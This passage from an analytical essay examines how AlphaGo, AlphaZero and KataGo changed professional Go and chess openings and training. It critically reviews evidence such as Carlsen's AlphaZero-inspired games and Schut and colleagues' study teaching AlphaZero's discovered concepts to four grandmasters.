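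Choi and colleagues also looked at games between younger and older players. The younger players won 53.1% of these games in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimate that younger players' chances of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. They attribute about 19% of this increase to better opening moves. We would expect such a gain if younger players had learned more from the programs. But a player who was 17 in 2015 would probably have improved by 2019 anyway, while a player of 45 might have declined. Game results also cannot show whether professionals as a whole improved, because every win for one player is a loss for another.

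## What players adopted, and whether their play became more alike

Win-rate ratings show that professionals' openings moved closer to the programs' choices, but not which ideas the players adopted. The best evidence for that is individual games and the players' comments on them.

### The early 3-3 invasion and longer joseki

Professionals had seldom invaded early, but in early 2017 they saw AlphaGo Master do it, before AlphaGo Zero's games came out.

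Nobody seems to have published a count of early 3-3 invasions in professional games before and after 2017, so the size of the change is uncertain. *PGD* (2022), a study of a large database of professional games, reports that players' moves matched a program's choices much more often after 2016. The increase was much larger in the first 50 moves than later in the game. A later dataset, *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), shows the same pattern. We would expect this pattern if players had adopted the programs' corner sequences, but other new opening moves could also have produced it.

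By 2026 the 3-3 invasion was so routine that a professional could have a very long reply prepared. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two extra stones, an advantage of about 18 points. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point early in the second game. Shin steered the game into the sequence professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki", which they have studied widely since AlphaGo popularised it. The first 53 moves took about five minutes, so Shin must have known most of the sequence beforehand.

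Older sequences have gone out of use. The Go commentator Park Jeong-sang told Michelle Kim, for a February 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, that nobody now plays some fundamental moves that used to be common sense. Griffin (2026) reprints the article as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, a report in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo (세계일보), describes the old joseki as practically discarded. This is probably an exaggeration, since AlphaGo Zero rediscovered five common joseki.

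### AlphaZero's ideas in Carlsen's games

The best-documented case in chess is Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time. Peter Heine Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts, wrote about AlphaZero's influence in the New in Chess article *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019). The article quotes Carlsen as saying in June 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Carlsen credited both AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

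These are three of Nielsen's examples, all from 2019:

| Carlsen's opponent | What Carlsen did | Connection with AlphaZero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakhriyar Mamedyarov | Gave up a pawn and pushed his rook's pawn to h6, crowding the black king | *Game Changer* has a chapter on this plan | Draw |
| Wesley So | Sacrificed a pawn on move 10 by pushing it to f4 | AlphaZero had played this move in the same position | Draw, which counted as a win for Carlsen under the tie-break rules |
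| Levon Aronian | Castled on the queen's side, where White had always castled on the king's side | AlphaZero tends to keep free squares around its king | Draw |

Carlsen's game against So is the clearest case of borrowing. Black usually moved a knight in that position, and *Game Changer* had published AlphaZero's alternative a few months earlier. The link is weaker in his game against Aronian, because AlphaZero had not played the move there and Nielsen says only that it "might approve". If the idea did come from AlphaZero, Carlsen applied it to a new position himself.

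The rook's pawn idea did not spread immediately. Mamedyarov could have pushed his own rook's pawn to h3 against Carlsen two months before their game in the table. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have played that move, but Mamedyarov continued in the traditional way, and no one considered the alternative in the live commentary or at the press conference.

In a 2022 paper, Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tried to establish AlphaZero's influence more formally by studying the world's leading players. They concluded that at least Carlsen, the player with the highest classical rating in history, had learned and adopted AlphaZero's new ideas. Others may have done the same. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reproduces the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), says González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta emphasise advancing the pawn on the h-file.

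González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta treat AlphaZero's arrival as an exogenous shock, an outside event whose timing did not depend on what chess players were doing. If Carlsen's play changed afterwards, this is evidence that AlphaZero was the cause, provided nothing else changed his play around the same time. But Carlsen also named Dubov as an influence. He could also have started playing more attacking chess in general, which would have led him to push the h-pawn more often even without AlphaZero. One could check this by counting attacking moves that AlphaZero did not favour. If those had also become more common, AlphaZero would be a less likely cause.

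Cowen accepts that players learned some ideas from AlphaZero but thinks those ideas improved play very little. He believes that finding more good players through the internet and studying endgames with ordinary engines each did much more for chess. He also doubts that AlphaZero explains much of Carlsen's improvement in 2019, when Carlsen did not lose a game. Cowen offers no measurements to support this ranking. Still, a player can adopt an idea without getting better results, and all three games in the table ended in draws.

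### Training with KataGo in 2026

Michelle Kim reports that it is now practically impossible to compete as a professional Go player without AI. Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning. The program puts a blue spot on the move it rates best, and he rearranges the stones to work out why. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours on this.

Shin Jin-seo, nicknamed "Shintelligence", matched AI's moves 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players, according to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go). Most of these matching moves need not be copied, since AlphaGo Zero's raw network agreed with professionals about half the time without either having studied the other. The difference of nine percentage points between Shin and the average is more informative, but he may have studied the programs more closely, or he may find more of the best moves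 by himself because he is the strongest player.

Programs have also replaced some of the training that professionals used to do together. Before AI, players thought the best way to study was to play a professional and then review the game together. Segye Ilbo reports that Sosohoe, a long-established study group, has lost its purpose because players now work alone with programs.

*류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, a 2026 report in the daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, describes an academy in Seoul where about 30 pupils aged 11 to 19 train to become professionals. Ryu Dong-wan, who runs it, finds programs very convenient for reviewing games, but he worries that pupils who always get the answer immediately will stop thinking for themselves and learn to solve only problems they have already seen. A ten-year-old who won a world youth title says he uses programs to look up a few openings before a tournament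 but otherwise prefers to play.

Strong programs are also available to players who had little access to strong human teachers. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that women had struggled to join the circles where the top men trained. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Kim Chae-young, another leading player, says that analysing men's games with AI gave her confidence because she could see their mistakes.

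These successes fit Nam's explanation but do not show how much the programs contributed. *PGD* notes that women were also getting more tournaments of their own. Michelle Kim adds that AI has narrowed the gap between players by improving everyone's openings. In the study of 25,000 games, however, the weakest players' openings improved only slightly more than those of the best, so the gap cannot have narrowed much in this way.

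### Why openings can become both newer and more alike

The Novelty Index rose sharply after 2016, but many players complain that openings now look the same. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in 2021 that he found it "very tiring and painful" to watch the same opening moves again and again.

Both can be true because the Novelty Index compares a game with earlier games, while Ke Jie compared players with one another. The following invented example has four games from before the programs arrived and four from after. As before, the index is 60 minus the number of the first new move.

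| Games | Opening | First new move | Novelty Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (before) | Four different established openings | 20 | 40 each |
| 5 (after) | A new opening learned from a program | 5 | 55 |
| 6 to 8 (after) | The same new opening, which each game leaves with a different move | 12 | 48 each |

The average index rises from 40 to almost 50, so the later games are more novel than the earlier ones. They are also more like one another, since the last four games share their first 11 moves, while the first four have different openings.

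This works only if players stop copying early enough. If games 6 to 8 had followed game 5 until move 29, each would have an index of 30 and the average would fall to about 36. In the real data, nearly every game is unique by move 21, so professionals can't be repeating whole 50-move openings, even if a program would suggest many of their individual moves.

Any increase in uniformity is more likely to be in the corners. If every player used the same three joseki, they could still fill the four corners in 81 different ways, before counting the order of moves. Many of these games would score as new on the Novelty Index, even though a spectator would keep seeing the same corner patterns.

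Players can match a program's moves more often without playing more alike. Suppose that in some position 30% of players choose the program's move and 70% choose a traditional one. Two players picked at random would choose the same move 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). If the program's share rises to 60%, they would agree only 52% of the time, because players' choices are split more evenly. Their play becomes more alike than it was at first only once the program's share passes 70%.

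Two studies measure variety in chess openings directly, but neither compares professionals before and after self-play programs appeared. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) finds that beginners' first moves as White are more varied than those of stronger players. Experts also play their favourite opening much more often than their second favourite. Players may therefore narrow their choices as they improve, even without copying anyone.

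The other study, *Diversifying AI* (2023), trained a group of AlphaZero players to differ from one another and counted how many different moves they chose in the same position. Across 3,233 chess openings, they chose an average of 1.26 different moves with one simulation per move, 2.45 with 400, and 1.65 with 100,000. Researchers could apply the same count to each year of professional Go, using the same number of games from each year because a larger sample would contain more different moves. Until someone does this, the evidence that Go openings have become more uniform is mainly what players and commentators say.

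In chess, shared preparation can also encourage variety. Jacobs writes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both sides have checked with engines. If both players know that a line leads to a draw, either may do better with a slightly worse move that the other has not studied. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won a game in which he played a Ruy Lopez move that engines had long rated inferior. Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title, said he had not seen the move in 25 years.

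### Copying a move, knowing when to play it, and understanding it

A player can copy a program's move without knowing when it would be a mistake, and even players with a good sense of when to use it may be unable to explain why it works.

There is strong evidence that players copied the programs. In his second game against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo followed the joseki for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. In chess, Carlsen sacrificed a pawn against So by playing a published move that AlphaZero had found in the same position.

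The same game also suggests that Shin knew when to use the joseki. The joseki could have ended more simply, but he chose a complicated variation that settled about a quarter of the board. He already had an 18-point lead, so this helped him by leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Later, with move 102, he cut a large white group and started a fight, although KataGo rated a quieter move higher. He won by 4.5 points.

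Shin had lost the first game after an unfamiliar opening. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that KataGo's second move approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have been a mistake worth about one point, but said it had made his whole month of preparation useless. This suggests that much of his preparation consisted of specific sequences, but he was not helpless without them, since he kept the lead until a fight in the middle of the game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that KataGo changed its opening again in the third game and that Shin won by 11.5 points.

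There is much less evidence that players understand why the new moves work. Kim Chae-young told Michelle Kim that learning from AI is about developing "a gut feeling, an intuition" more than reasoning through each move. Nam says even the best players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. A seventeen-year-old pupil at Ryu's academy calls AI a source of model answers that nobody can completely understand.

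However, a player who cannot explain a move may still have learned something general from it. Kim Chae-young had to give up intuitions she had built over years, and if the new ones help her choose good moves in unfamiliar positions, she has learned more than a list of sequences. The tests of memorisation suggest that professionals did more than memorise whole openings. But if they had learned broad principles, we would also expect clear gains in the middle game, and the gains there were small. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player who regularly reviews games with AI, even concludes that programs have had a minimal impact on human performance. This seems too pessimistic about the opening, where professionals now make fewer large mistakes.

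Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, objects to this way of learning mainly on artistic grounds. He told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that he made a similar comparison in 2024. He acknowledges that Shin, today's best player, is stronger, and in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) he calls the gap between them the difference between heaven and earth.

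But Lee also wrote in *8 years later* (2024) that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas. His objection applies best to the opening, where a player can prepare dozens of moves at home. In the middle game, players soon have to make their own decisions. An official at the Korea Baduk Association told Segye Ilbo that players often leave the program's line because they cannot follow it all the way, and that many of today's fights in the centre begin there.

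## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

Players who study a program's games have to spot the new ideas themselves, and may overlook ideas they have no name for. The probes that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero have a similar limit, since they detect only concepts that someone has already defined. A team from DeepMind and the University of Oxford therefore searched AlphaZero's network for concepts without deciding in advance what to look for, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report that all four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lessons than before. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared as a preprint in October 2023.

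### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, called a concept vector. The vector gives each activation in a layer a weight, and the weighted sum should be higher where the concept is more present.

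A probe learns its weights from positions that somebody has labelled. Here there are no labels, so the method uses AlphaZero's own choices:

1. AlphaZero runs a tree search from a position. The researchers record the line it prefers, meaning the whole sequence of moves and replies.
2. They take a second line from the same search that AlphaZero rejected because it had a lower value estimate or fewer visits. If the two lines come out nearly equal, they drop the pair, because the choice may have been arbitrary.
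3. They record the network's activations for every position in both lines.
4. They solve for the sparsest vector that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step.

The last step is this optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for all t ≤ T

The vector v holds the weights. The activations after t moves are z⁺(t) in the preferred line and z⁻(t) in the rejected one, and T is the length of the lines. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small forces most weights to exactly zero. As written, a vector of zeros would meet every condition, so a useful solution also requires a minimum gap between the two sides, such as 1.

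An invented example shows why the sum of the weights matters. Suppose a layer has three activations and each line has two positions. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the preferred line's gives 0.5, 1 and 0 at the first position, and 0.5, −1 and 1 at the second. The weights 0, 1 and 2 produce a gap of 1 at both positions, and their sum is 3. The weights 2, 0 and 0 produce the same gaps with a sum of 2, so the method picks these, which use only the activation that is higher in the preferred line at both positions.

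Some plans aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reverse the inequality, so that the concept is weaker in the preferred line. They also add rejected lines that branch off later, after AlphaZero has played one or more of its preferred moves. Each added line brings more conditions, which makes it harder for a meaningless vector to fit.

Researchers can still nearly always find a vector that fits, whether or not it represents a concept, because the vector has many more weights than conditions to satisfy. If they compare a preferred line of 20 positions with 15 rejected lines, there are 300 conditions, but the vector has 16,384 weights, one for each activation in layer 19 of the network. Schut and colleagues expect many of their vectors to represent familiar concepts or to apply to only one position, so the evidence that any represent new knowledge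 depends on how they filtered them.

### Which concepts another network could learn

The researchers first looked for positions where AlphaZero might have learned something late in training. They compared two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions' policy priors favoured different moves.

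For each candidate vector, the researchers then collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This eases the attack and gives Black time to respond, but according to AlphaZero's analysis it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

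The prototypes made it possible to test whether a concept is teachable:

1. The researchers chose a student, the latest earlier version of AlphaZero whose first choice matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions.
2. They trained the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
3. They measured how often the two networks chose the same move in prototypes that the student had not seen.
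4. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's move probabilities, summed over the training prototypes. This sum is zero when the two networks' probabilities match exactly.

A student version of AlphaZero, taken after 16,000 training steps, learned much faster from prototype positions than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher about as often as a version trained for 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The test positions were new to the student, so it could not have memorised the answers.

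This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the student, so most candidates probably failed because earlier versions of AlphaZero already agreed with the final one too often. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how hard the concepts were to learn.

Even on random positions, students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore taught at least some general chess skill that was not specific to the concept. This matters for the later test on people.

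### Does AlphaZero's network contain chess that people lack?

Human players may already know a concept that can be taught to them. To look for new concepts, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. They used rank as a rough estimate of the number of concepts.

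| Where in the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (description of the board) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last layer of the main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, which produces the policy prior | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have 412 more dimensions than human games at layer 19, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack. They looked for concepts in these two layers. They argue that more varied positions don't explain the difference, because the rank of AlphaZero's games is slightly lower than that of human games at the input.

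The input rank can't settle this, because it doesn't reflect which entries occur together. For example, a board description might have only two entries, "white knight on f5" and "black pawn on h6". One set of games has positions with each entry but none with both, while a second set also has positions with both. Both sets have an input rank of 2. But if a later layer has an additional activation for the combination, the first set has a rank of 2 there and the second a rank of 3. The network is the same in both cases, so the extra dimension comes from the positions alone.

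AlphaZero's network has also trained only on positions from its own games, so it may have learned to distinguish those more finely than positions typical of human play. Repeating the measurement with a network trained on human games would test this. If human positions then had the higher rank, the measure would mostly reflect which positions a network was trained on.

Human games may also contain features that AlphaZero's lack, even though AlphaZero's have the higher rank. The two ranks add up to 16,126, which is less than the 16,384 dimensions available, so the two sets of games could have these ranks without sharing any direction, though they surely overlap a great deal. Games are also an incomplete record of human knowledge, because a grandmaster may know an idea and never get the chance to play it.

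The second test looks at each concept vector separately. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the activations of each set of games vary. The novelty score then compares how well the two sets of directions can rebuild the vector:

novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

Here uᵢʰ are the directions from human games, uᵢᵃ are those from AlphaZero's games, and βᵢ and γᵢ are the weights that best reconstruct v. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reconstruct v with less error. The researchers used the same number of directions from each side so that the higher rank of AlphaZero's games would not decide the result. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried.

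The novelty filter removed a further 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. At these rates, about 240 of 10,000 candidates would be teachable and 175 would pass both filters. The novelty filter may let too many concepts through, because the vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games and would probably fit the directions from those games better even if the concepts weren't new. Extracting vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many pass the filter would give a baseline.

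Schut and colleagues expect even a concept that passes their tests to resemble known ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term compensation, and to be new in the kinds of position where it applies. *Game Changer* could also show, at most, this kind of novelty in AlphaZero's use of the rook's pawn and its quiet sacrifices.

### The test with four grandmasters

The participants are in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all hold or have held a world championship title. The journal version doesn't name them, but the preprint's acknowledgements list Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. No published source links their names to scores. Gukesh became world champion in 2024, Hou is a former women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave has won the world title in blitz, a fast form of chess. Kramnik had already worked with the DeepMind team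 on McGrath's study, so at least one participant knew AlphaZero's play well.

The test had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The puzzles were prototypes, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.
2. The grandmaster then saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. Finally, the grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

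The researchers did not explain the concepts in words or tell the players which puzzles belonged together. They relied on a common method of chess training, in which students solve a set of puzzles on one theme. They gave each grandmaster different concepts, 13 across the whole group, because they wanted to test as many as possible and could not know which ones people would be able to learn.

The preprint gives the scores only as percentages. The journal version prints the number of puzzles solved:

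| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's score after the lesson differs between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint gives 44%, which is 7 out of 16. The journal version gives 7 out of 15, but it also gives a gain of six percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles. One puzzle may have been left out of the journal's count. Counting all 16 would lower the combined score only from 47% to 46%.

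The combined gain is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points if every puzzle counts as an independent trial. The interval should probably be wider, because puzzles on the same concept resemble one another and each player solved at least 24 puzzles. By a cruder calculation, all four players would improve one time in 16 even if the lessons had no effect and each player was as likely to do worse as better.

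Schut and colleagues report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But they also report that scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Even with the smallest spread consistent with these results, the standard error would be about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still pass the usual test of significance, but by a much smaller margin.

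### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe two of the puzzles the player failed to solve before the lesson.

In one position, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster puts a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. AlphaZero has used an extra move to get the bishop there, but it has also drawn Black's pawn from h7 to h6.

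Its importance becomes clear four moves later. White's queen has captured a pawn on d4, and Black moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's attack on the queen. AlphaZero ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop that captured it. By the usual values, White has given up nine points for six and has no immediate attack, so White continues developing pieces. According to AlphaZero's analysis, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

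The individual ideas are familiar. Players often provoke a pawn move to create a weakness, and queen sacrifices are famous because they are rare. The grandmaster missed that a weakness provoked on move 9 would decide whether a queen sacrifice on move 13 worked.

The other puzzle also starts with a quiet move, when White's queen goes to d2 on move 21. In the line AlphaZero calculates, White later pushes the b-pawn two squares and lets Black's queen take it with check, even though White's king is right behind the pawn. White gives up more material to open lines, brings the queen in to support the attack, and ends up with the advantage. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the queen move useful because it keeps a black knight out of e4 and protects f4, but said the plan of breaking with the b-pawn was "not natural".

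It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice, but they warn that this description may not fully capture the concept. They also built a graph that links concept vectors to named concepts, such as those Stockfish uses. The graph links this concept's vector to space, the amount of room a side's pieces have, and to recapturing. These links fit the two puzzles, but they would also fit a great many others.

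The improvement from zero to two could also be luck. If a player learned nothing and had a 25% chance of solving each puzzle, the average before the lessons, they would solve none of the first four and at least two of the next four about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, we would expect to see this about once. The example shows the kind of idea the players were asked to find, but it is weak evidence that this player learned it.

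### The concepts that brought no gain

The players did no better after the lesson on five of the 13 concepts, and on two of those five they did worse. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* presents one such concept, which a grandmaster did not learn, alongside the one with the queen sacrifice. The obvious explanation is that even these players cannot learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from four examples.

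The scores are consistent with all 13 concepts being equally learnable. Suppose the lesson raised the chance of solving any puzzle from 25% to 47%. With only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, a player would still show no gain on a given concept 38% of the time. That works out to about five of the 13 concepts, which is the number observed. If nobody had learned anything, we would expect gains on about five concepts by luck, but there were eight. Overall, the results suggest some improvement, but we can't tell from them which concepts are learnable and which aren't.

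Schut and colleagues suggest that when a player's score fell, the new puzzles may have been harder, the concept may have been hard to teach, or the player may have overthought the position. A player who has just seen several surprising solutions might reject a correct move because it looks too simple. The journal version omits the individual answers for privacy reasons, so others cannot check which moves the players chose instead.

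The teachability filter offers little guidance on which concepts a person can learn. The student network trained on the prototypes 50 times and saw the teacher's probability for every legal move, while a grandmaster had four examples per concept and a fixed amount of time. But a grandmaster can ask why a plan works, and someone who understands the reason may need only one example.

### What else could have raised the scores

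The study had no control group of grandmasters, although the researchers did train student networks on random positions as a control. They could have similarly shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions between the two sets of puzzles. If those grandmasters' scores had risen as much as the others', the concepts would not explain the improvement.

This possibility is serious because the researchers chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and in the puzzles they describe, the natural move is wrong. A player who noticed this during the lesson could do better on the new puzzles by distrusting the first move that came to mind, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues call this explanation priming in the journal version. They think it is less likely for players at this level, because such players routinely look for non-obvious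 ideas. They may be right, but the first grandmaster solved none of 12 puzzles before the lesson, so this habit had not been enough to solve them.

Mixing in ordinary positions would help separate the two explanations. Players who had learned to distrust natural moves without learning the concepts would do worse in positions where the natural move is best.

The players also solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, because by then they had seen the solutions to the first set. The second set may have been easier. The journal version adds that the researchers divided the puzzles at random, so neither set should have been easier by design, but with just four puzzles per concept in each set, they could still have differed by chance. Only one player studied each concept. If two players had done so and solved the sets in opposite order, the difference in difficulty would have cancelled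 out.

A larger problem is that the score measures agreement with AlphaZero, a weakness it shares with the ratings of professional Go players by the programs they had studied. A grandmaster can raise the score by switching from an equally good move to AlphaZero's, and positions where two versions of the program disagree may often have two moves of similar value. Schut and colleagues do report a real difference in value for some puzzles, such as the one with the queen's retreat to c1. Stockfish could check all the puzzles independently by measuring how much the players' moves lose before and after the lesson.

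The players took the final test as part of the same study, and nobody tested whether they remembered the ideas months later or used them in tournament games. In a game, players have to notice for themselves that a position contains something unusual. That is a large part of the skill, and a puzzle doesn't test it because players already know there is something to find.

The journal version describes the result as a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. The players probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions of this kind, but it is unclear whether they learned 13 separate concepts, a few of them, or one general lesson about quiet moves and surprising sacrifices.

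### A move that is best and still wrong

The grandmasters' comments were mostly admiring. They called the ideas clever and the positions very complicated, and one said after seeing AlphaZero's solution that the idea was very nice but hard to spot. But *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also quotes a grandmaster who called one of AlphaZero's choices "practically definitely a wrong move".

When chess players say "practically", they usually mean in a real game, with a clock running and an opponent who makes mistakes. A move can hold the advantage against every reply and still be a poor choice for someone who then has to find ten difficult moves in a row. If that is what the grandmaster meant, the comment is compatible with AlphaZero's analysis. The grandmaster may have understood the plan but decided against playing it, which would count as a failure to learn in the test.

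This fits one of two explanations that Schut and colleagues offer for why AlphaZero plays differently from people. They say AlphaZero trained to play optimally, while human players compete. A human player can exploit an opponent's fatigue, shortage of time or limited strength, and has to allow for the same weaknesses in their own play. "Optimally" is too strong, since AlphaZero learned to beat copies of itself and may have blind spots, as KataGo does with rings of stones. But its opponent never got tired and was never much weaker than AlphaZero, so training did not favor positions whose only advantage is that people find them difficult.

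Their other explanation is that people and AlphaZero learned to connect positions with concepts differently. If the enemy king is weak and the heavy pieces are nearby, people think of attack and may never seriously consider moving to the other side of the board. In the researchers' account, AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides.

The puzzles illustrate this difference well, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers selected them for being late to appear in AlphaZero's training and unlike human games, so it is unsurprising that human habits fail in them. The researchers suggest that these habits hide AlphaZero's move from grandmasters, but they call this explanation speculation. Testing it would require an unselected sample of positions and a count of how often grandmasters never consider AlphaZero's move and how often they consider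 it and reject it. Only the first would support the explanation. The researchers asked the players to write down their thoughts on each puzzle, so the material for a small version of this count may already exist.

### Later work on explaining a program's moves

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the grandmaster test by October 2026. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks that few researchers have tried to use the knowledge of superhuman programs to teach people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues examined only standard chess, which could matter if some of the concepts depend on familiar arrangements of the pieces. The same paper mentions another network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops to near amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row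 pieces start in a shuffled order.

The closest later work tries to put a program's ideas into words, a problem that the grandmaster study avoided. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) gave eight large language models two groups of positions, one that arises after Stockfish's best move and one after a weaker move. The models had to name a feature present in the first group and absent from the second, and write it as a short computer program. Press and Golubev then tested the feature on positions the model had not seen.

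Some of the negative examples were "nearby negatives", in which the game begins with the best move, but the stronger side later makes a mistake and loses the advantage. The board still looks much like the successful ones. A feature such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the original examples perfectly but fail on these, because the pawn is still on d6 after the advantage is lost. A feature's score is its accuracy on the group of positions it handles worst.

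When the researchers asked directly for an explanation, the best of the eight models scored 17.3% on average. In their own method, a model first builds a collection of general features, testing each on 200,000 positions, and then chooses those that fit the move in question. Scores with this method ranged from 17.4% to 29.6%. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the new method's in about 60% of 232 choices, but the confidence interval, from 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split. The players judged only which explanation was better, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations helped them play.

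A test like the one given to the grandmasters could also usefully include similar positions where the idea doesn't work. In the ninth-move puzzle, AlphaZero's queen sacrifice works only because Black's pawn is on h6. A player who has understood the idea should sacrifice the queen when the pawn is there, but not when it is still on h7. A player who has learned only that AlphaZero often makes surprising sacrifices would give up the queen in both positions.

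## Which part of the program a new strategy comes from

A common explanation of the strategies that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero found goes like this:

1. The programs saw no human games.
2. They play strategies that people did not play.
3. These strategies therefore come from the search and the objective of winning, not from a learned prior.

The first two statements are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. They rule out only a prior learned from people, and the programs have a policy prior that they learned from their own games.

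Training keeps copying the results of searches into this prior. Move B in the worked example started with a prior of 1%, and the search gave it 67.5% of the visits. After enough rounds of training on such results, the finished network might give B a prior of 90% and play it without any search, even though a search during training discovered the move.

Something like this must have happened in Go, because AlphaGo Zero's raw network predicted professional moves less accurately than the network trained on human games. The test used no search, so the prior itself had moved away from human play.

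The common explanation also leaves out the value estimate and the rules, and either could be responsible for a strategy.

### Changing one part at a time

One way to find out what a part contributes is to change it and leave the others as they are.

| Part | How to change it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Search in training | Train a new network with very short searches, then give it the usual search at play time | Moves that only a longer search can find would enter the prior late or never |
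| Search at play time | Let the finished network play its most probable move | Departures already in the prior would remain, but those that depend on calculation would disappear |
| Value estimate | Give the finished program another network's value estimates and keep its prior and search | The search could choose differently where the two networks disagree about who is better |
| Objective | Reward large wins or quick wins | The program would stop giving away points or delaying checkmate in won games |
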